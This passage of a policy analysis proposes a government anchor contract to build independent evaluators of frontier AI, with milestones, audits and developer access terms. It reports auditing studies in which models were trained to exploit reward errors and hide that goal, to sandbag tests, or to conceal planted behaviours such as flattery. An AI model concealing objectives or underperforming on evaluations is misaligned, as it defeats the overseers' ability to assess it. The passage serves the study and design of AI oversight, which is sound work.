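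Letting AI verifiers write their own criteria is more flexible than CMMC, because they can update their tests without waiting for a new federal standard, but it also gives them more room to be lenient. Defence assessors all have to use the same 110 requirements. If companies can choose among AI verifiers, a verifier could win customers by setting an easier test. Protection from lawsuits would make this worse, because a company would want the easiest certificate to get that gave it the protection. The state could revoke a lenient verifier's licence, but only if it could recognise leniency, which takes the same expertise as buying evaluations directly.

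The draft Great American AI Act would have CAISI license verifiers to oversee frontier models for catastrophic risks. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares it with proposals from two developers:

| | Great American AI Act draft | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Licensed by CAISI | Licensed, with some pooled funding | Hired by the developer |
| What CAISI sets | Safety outcomes | Safety outcomes | The audit method |
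| If a model is too dangerous | Attorneys general can go to court | The government can block or deter its release | The government advises |

Fathom calls OpenAI's version the weakest at separating developers from their assessors. Anthropic's includes safeguards against developers shopping for lenient evaluators. But licensing verifiers does not determine who pays them. If each developer chooses a licensed verifier from a list and pays for its own assessment, the verifiers will face much the same pressure to be lenient as Gujarat's certified auditors did.

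States have moved more cautiously. Virginia ordered a study of the idea in April 2026, and Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May. Like the California laws on evaluators, these measures may help customers identify qualified verifiers, but they don't require any company to hire one.

### The October 2026 purchasing clause

The federal government could create demand more directly by requiring an outside evaluation of any AI it buys. GSA, which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, issued standard terms for buying AI in autumn 2026, and they became mandatory for its new contracts on 19 October. The terms do not appear to require outside evaluation.

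*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government "reserves the right to conduct automated assessments" of a language model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors. The government can also suspend use of the model at any time. Contractors must supply documents and testing methods on request, according to *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026).

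An agency could presumably hire an independent evaluator to run these assessments. Under the clause, a contractor has seven days to report a change that significantly weakens a model's safeguards or performance, and the agency could then order a new test. But a right to run automated tests is much narrower than the access to staff and internal records that a deep audit needs.

The government may also test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that this could mean very different things to different people. An evaluator working under the clause might have to score something nobody has defined, for a client with a political interest in the result.

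GSA plans to issue a formal rule later, with another public comment period. That rule could require an independent evaluation of the riskiest uses, such as deciding who gets benefits, by an evaluator the agency chooses.

### Build capacity first, or mandate first?

The argument for building capacity first is that a mandate cannot work without people to do the assessments. MeriTalk's *CMMC Pause Divides Cyber Experts on Compliance Future* reports that, as CMMC's deadline approached, Davies cited "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity" as a reason for the suspension. A government that mandates AI audits too early may have to choose between long delays and poor work. It may also write today's methods into law before anyone has developed better ones.

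Supporters of an early mandate reply that capacity will not appear without customers. Defence contractors had to meet the cybersecurity standards for years before CMMC, but this requirement alone did not produce an industry of accredited assessors. Fathom argues instead that catastrophic risks are too serious for verification to be optional, although it favours a voluntary system for lesser harms. Waiting until the industry is ready could also delay a mandate indefinitely, since developers that dislike audits can always argue that evaluators need more time.

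The right order probably depends on the market. CMMC needed enough assessors for 80,000 companies. In the earlier illustration of frontier AI, ten developers each commissioned four evaluations a year, and a few specialised organisations could probably handle those 40. But nobody can yet perform the deepest audits, and a mandate alone cannot change that. A government could require the standard tests now and pay for the development of harder ones. A mandate covering every business that uses AI to screen job applicants would be more like CMMC and would need years of preparation.

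A government could also combine the two approaches by promising to buy evaluations itself if it suspends a mandate. In the earlier break-even example, a firm had to sell 20 evaluations to recover its initial $20 million. Suppose a mandate would bring the firm 30 sales, but the firm sees a 40% chance that the government will suspend the mandate before any sales are made. The firm then expects only 18 sales and stays out of the market. If the government promises to buy 10 evaluations in that case, expected sales rise to 22 and the firm enters.

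Under this promise, the government would pay nothing if it kept the mandate, but suspending the mandate would cost it more. The firm would still lose $10 million after a suspension, so it would have to judge how likely a suspension was.

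## A worked contract tested against the failures of the precedents

Suppose a government sets aside $120 million over three years to build up independent evaluators of frontier AI. The budget, dates, prices and pass marks below are illustrative assumptions. In the first year, three firms can each earn up to $10 million by passing five milestones. The government then picks two of the firms and guarantees to buy ten evaluations a year from each for two years.

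| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Milestones | 3 firms × 5 milestones × $2 million | $30 million |
| Guaranteed evaluations | 2 firms × 10 a year × 2 years × $2 million | $80 million |
| Acceptance tests and repeat checks | – | $10 million |
| Total | – | $120 million |

Twenty evaluations a year would cover four models from each of five developers. The $2 million price is high enough for thorough work. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an audit at the lowest of their four assurance levels costs $300,000 to $600,000, and one at the second level $1 million or more. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says a set of automated tests takes one to two weeks, including the report, and $2 million would be far too much for that. A government that wanted both thorough audits and automated tests should price them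 separately.

Assume that each evaluation takes five person-years at $300,000 per person-year. It then costs the firm $1.5 million and leaves a margin of $500,000, and a firm needs 50 staff to do ten a year. Assume also that a firm spends $20 million getting ready, half from the milestone payments and half from private backers.

A firm that wins the guaranteed orders earns $10 million on them, exactly enough to repay its backers. The firm that misses out loses $10 million. With a two-in-three chance of winning, each firm loses about $3.3 million on average, so it should join only if it also expects about seven private sales. A guarantee of 20 sales was enough by itself in the earlier break-even example, but not here, because firms have to compete for it and their backers share the cost.

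### The five milestones

Each milestone pays $2 million.

| Milestone | Month | What the firm must do to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Team and independence | 1 | Name its lead evaluators, publish its funding and its staff's ties to AI developers, and show that no lead evaluator owns shares in a company the firm will test |
| 2. Money and security | 3 | Show $10 million from private backers other than AI developers, and pass a security inspection |
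| 3. Planted flaws | 6 | Identify at least 12 of 20 planted flaws, and raise false alarms on no more than two of ten clean models |
| 4. Repeatable tests | 9 | Run 100 standard test tasks on one model, with a second team reproducing at least 90 of the results |
| 5. Full evaluation | 12 | Evaluate a frontier model with its developer's cooperation, and satisfy outside reviewers that the evidence supports each conclusion |

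The first two milestones pay $4 million before a firm has shown that it can find anything, much as NASA's early payments to SpaceX did.

The fifth milestone depends most on judgement, so reviewers need a common way to mark reports. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) offers a starting point. Its method includes a rubric of good practice for each stage of building and running an AI system, and a template for the final report. The researchers tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing, and interviewed six experts. The method would need adapting for frontier models, which are much harder to assess than either tool.

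An outside panel should decide who passes, because officials eager to create suppliers could repeat NASA's mistake with Starliner. Once a supplier passes, the government could pay it within days, as NASA did in its cargo programme.

### Testing evaluators with planted flaws

A government can test an evaluator by giving it models whose flaws are already known. Researchers at Anthropic ran such a test in 2025. They trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that objective. Four teams then searched for the objective without being told what it was, and three found it. The team that failed could only send prompts to the model, while the other three also had its weights and training data. All three firms in the programme should therefore get the same access, or the test will partly measure differences in access.

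That exercise had no harmless models, so it could not show whether a team would raise false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) included some. A sandbagging model hides what it can do. One team prepared five models, two that underperformed on certain tests and three harmless ones that could have odd habits. A second team of three or four people had to work out which were which. To win, it had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging and at most 50% confident that each harmless one was, and a referee had to find its evidence clear.

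The testers spent 160 person-hours and classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. After another 80 hours, in which they could also retrain the models, they got two right, compared with an average of 2.5 for random guessing.

This result shows why a government should never pay by the number of problems found. At $100,000 for each model they flagged, the testers would have earned $400,000 in the first round, $300,000 of it for false alarms. Under the contract, the government pays $2 million for an evaluation, whatever the firm finds. Scores on planted flaws affect only whether a firm passes the milestone and remains eligible for orders.

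In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger collection of 56 models. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each model, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained the model not to admit to it. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its planted behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

| Test | Agent's success rate |
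|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only, all models | 35.5% |
| Chat plus the best tool, all models | 58.0% |
| Hardest group of models, average across tools | 22.2% |

The agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so today's strongest models would probably do better. But the scores varied so much that a pass mark of 12 out of 20 could be easy with one set of models and almost impossible with another. Before any firm starts, the government should run a standard agent on its own 30 models and set the pass mark above the agent's score. It should also allow only one guess per model. Otherwise, anyone who knew the list of 14 behaviours could name ten of them for every model and be right about 71% of the time without looking at the models.

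The number of models matters too. Suppose a good evaluator has a 75% chance of finding each flaw and a weak one has a 40% chance, and that finding one flaw doesn't affect the chance of finding another. The table shows how often each evaluator would find enough flaws.

| Flaws needed to pass | Good evaluator passes | Weak evaluator passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 8 | 89% | 17% |
| 12 of 20 | 96% | 6% |

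A test with 30 models need not be expensive to take. Taylor's testers spent 48 hours per model over the two rounds, so 30 models would take 1,440 hours, or about $225,000 of staff time. Building the models is a bigger problem, because people cannot repeat the test once they know the answers. Firms could practise on the public AuditBench models, but the government would have to keep its own set secret and replace it after each use.

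Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour developed on its own. Taylor and colleagues point out that models deliberately trained to fool testers may be harder to catch than models that became deceptive by accident. Nobody yet knows which problem matters more, so a pass should count as a minimum qualification.

### Checking the evaluations the government buys

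After the milestones, evaluators would work on real models, whose flaws nobody knows in advance. A separate office would assign each model to one of the two firms at random and have a second team repeat a sample of the work, as in the Gujarat experiment. But repeating a fifth of the 40 evaluations in full would cost $16 million, more than the whole budget for checks. The second team could instead repeat a random quarter of the work in each of eight evaluations, at about $500,000 each:

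| Use of the $10 million | Cost |
|---|---|
| Partial repeats of eight evaluations | $4.0 million |
| Three expert officials for three years | $2.7 million |
| Planted models and referees | $3.3 million |

Three officials are very few, even compared with the small office that ran NASA's cargo programme, so the government would have to borrow testers from an existing institute, such as the AI Security Institute or CAISI.

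The office should choose what to repeat only after it receives the report, so the evaluator cannot take extra care over that part. For standard tests, the second team would run the same tasks and compare results. For an open-ended search, it could read the first team's records and judge whether it would draw the same conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring this kind of agreement between auditors. By reading the records, the second team would catch an evaluator that exaggerated or ignored its own evidence, but it would miss one that had barely searched unless the records also showed how the first team spent its time.

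### Getting access to the models

The contract binds the government and the evaluator, but most of the work also depends on the developer. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the four companies in its pilot let METR see their internal models' raw written reasoning and, except where METR noted otherwise, removed nothing important to its conclusions.

METR's later work at Anthropic shows how much a developer can still withhold from the public. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. That is a valuable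 safeguard, but outsiders still have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

A developer can also decline to invite an evaluator back. Bak-Coleman argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's standard cannot stop the prospect of future access from influencing an evaluator's current findings.

The access agreement that each developer signs before the first order could include these terms:

1. The government chooses the evaluator. The developer can object only on grounds of security or a conflict of interest.
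2. The evaluator gets the same access as the developer's own senior risk staff, which is what the AI Evaluator Forum asks for in its open letter.
3. The developer does not read, keep or train on the evaluator's test questions.
4. The developer keeps the tested version of the model available for 60 days, so that a second team can repeat part of the work.
5. The developer has 30 days to request redactions, for listed reasons such as security or customers' privacy. The government's reviewers see the full report, and the public version states what kind of evidence is missing and whether the conclusions depend on it.
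6. A mediator settles disputes quickly. If the developer refuses access without a good reason, the evaluator can count that against it, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

Some developers might sign willingly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic was paying the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. But Anthropic has not offered to let a government choose its evaluators.

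If a developer is reluctant, the government could make the agreement a condition of buying from it. Brundage and colleagues recommend audit requirements in public purchasing, especially for health and defence. Such a condition would have no effect on a developer that did not want government customers. If two of the five developers refused, 16 of the 40 evaluations, worth $32 million, could cover only what any user can see. The government should bear that risk, because it can pressure developers and a small evaluator cannot. It could order more evaluations of the other developers' models, or pay less for tests of the public versions.

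### A firm misses its third milestone

If a firm fails the planted-flaw test, the government loses the $4 million it has already paid and keeps the other $6 million. That is 40% of the firm's possible award, a much larger share than NASA lost on Rocketplane Kistler. Payments of $1 million, $1 million, $2 million, $3 million and $3 million would halve the loss, but firms would have to raise another $2 million themselves in the first months, which would favour those with rich backers.

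About 4% of good evaluators would miss the flaw target through bad luck, so the contract should allow one more attempt with new models. Only about 0.2% of good evaluators would miss the target twice, but a second attempt raises a weak evaluator's chance of reaching it from 6% to 11%. A third attempt would help weak firms even more, and NASA's experience with Rocketplane Kistler suggests that extending a deadline can merely delay failure.

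Losing one of the three firms also ends the competition for orders, because both remaining firms will win orders if they pass. The $6 million would exactly cover a newcomer's first three milestones, but the newcomer would finish at least six months behind the others.

### The test goes out of date

Suppose developers release a new kind of AI agent a year after purchases begin, and the existing tests barely challenge it. If officials take six months to approve better tests, the government will spend $20 million on ten evaluations that reveal little.

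The contract could reduce this loss by letting an independent panel revise the tests every three months, with a limit on the extra work a firm must do at its own expense. If the limit were $200,000 per evaluation, a firm could lose up to $2 million of its $5 million annual margin. Beyond the limit, the government would pay the difference or accept fewer evaluations.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions their findings depend on, and want the findings to lapse automatically when those conditions change, such as when the developer updates the model. The government could then exchange one $2 million evaluation for four short retests at $500,000 each. This would suit a year with many small updates, while a year with one very different model would need more full evaluations.

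### Private demand never appears

When the guaranteed orders end, each firm loses $20 million a year in revenue but still has a $15 million payroll. To keep all 50 of its staff, each firm would need about eight private sales a year at the government's price. Without those sales, the two firms would have to dismiss most of their 100 evaluators.

The government would have spent $120 million on 40 evaluations, or $3 million each. The same money could have employed 133 testers for three years at $300,000 a year each, with nothing left for computing. If officials think private demand is unlikely, hiring government testers is probably the better use of the money.

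A more gradual end would help. The government could order ten evaluations in the first year, six in the second and four in the third, instead of ten in each of two years. It would still pay each firm $40 million, but a firm would lose only $8 million of annual revenue when the orders stopped.

Few of the new customers could be AI developers. With random assignment, both firms would soon have evaluated all five major developers, and the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions would then rule out other significant business with them. Unless the government accepted a return to "auditee pays", the firms would have to sell to insurers and companies that use AI, or work for a pooled fund.

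### Only one supplier remains

If one firm closes after the first year of purchases, the government still needs that firm's remaining ten evaluations, worth $20 million. The other firm must deliver its own ten at the agreed price, but it can ask for more to take on the closed firm's ten. A 42% increase, like the one in SpaceX's cargo agreement, would add $8.4 million.

The firm that missed out on the guaranteed orders could serve as a reserve if the government gave it the repeat checks. That work would bring in $2 million a year, enough to employ six or seven people. They could not take over ten evaluations immediately, but they would know the tests and already have a secure office. They could also use the test code and records the contract required the departing firm to deposit. This creates a conflict of interest because the reserve firm would gain if its rivals' work looked bad, so government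 testers should decide any disagreement.

### The government dislikes a finding

Suppose a ministry has bought an AI system, and one of the assurance firms reports that the system leaks confidential data. The firm has a year of guaranteed orders left, worth $20 million. If the ministry can cancel them for free, the firm loses that revenue and still has 50 staff to pay. If the ministry has to pay the full $20 million, it saves nothing by cancelling.

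A smaller payment would give less protection. For example, a payment covering six months of salaries and a year's lost margin would be $12.5 million, so the government would save $7.5 million by cancelling. Full compensation is expensive if the government's needs change for ordinary reasons, but the right to exchange evaluations for other kinds of tests should cover most of those cases. A firm that failed its repeat checks would get no compensation, which is another reason to keep the ministry out of those checks.

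The ministry could also wait and refuse to order anything more. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. At first, this government would provide all of them. If buyers ordered equal amounts, it would take at least seven to bring each one's share below 15%. NAAIMES (2026), a network of nine countries and the European Union working on AI measurement methods, calls third-party evaluators crucial. If its ten members shared the orders equally, each would provide 10% of the fees. The network has no known plan to buy evaluations together.

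Both the ministry and the developer may ask for redactions, so the published report should state who removed what. Otherwise the ministry could hide an embarrassing result and let readers assume the developer was protecting a trade secret.

### How the precedents compare

None of the precedents combined guaranteed orders with a direct check on whether an evaluator was any good. Each one is useful for a different part of the contract.

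| Precedent | What the buyer bought | How it checked success | Who else bought | Main failure | Fit with AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA cargo | Development milestones, then deliveries | Design reviews, then cargo reaching the station | Satellite owners, who used the same rockets | Long delays, and one company that could not raise enough money | Good model for staged payments, but no result as clear as a delivery |
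| NASA's later programmes | Crew flights, lunar landings, spacesuits and station designs | Reviews, test flights and landings | Few customers | Companies withdrew, and NASA knew too little about Starliner | Warning about weak private demand and hands-off supervision |
| Pneumococcal vaccine | Doses at a price set in advance | Trials, WHO review and a written specification | Richer countries | Early shortages, and little sign of faster research | Good for expanding standard tests, poor for inventing new audits |
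| Frontier's carbon removal | Small early purchases, then tonnes removed | Approved protocols and outside verifiers | Mainly Microsoft | Slow deliveries and dependence on one large buyer | Best model for checking work that buyers cannot see |
| Air Force open awards | Short research projects | A research report | Other military offices | No evidence on whether the products worked | Good for finding new methods before buying in volume |
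| Defense Innovation Unit | Prototypes | Trials with military partners | Some commercial customers | Many prototypes led to no production order | Shows the need to set aside money for later orders |
| Pentagon AI testing agreement | The right to order tests from 79 suppliers | No recorded orders to check | Any federal agency could order | No guaranteed purchases | Closest service, but not an anchor contract |
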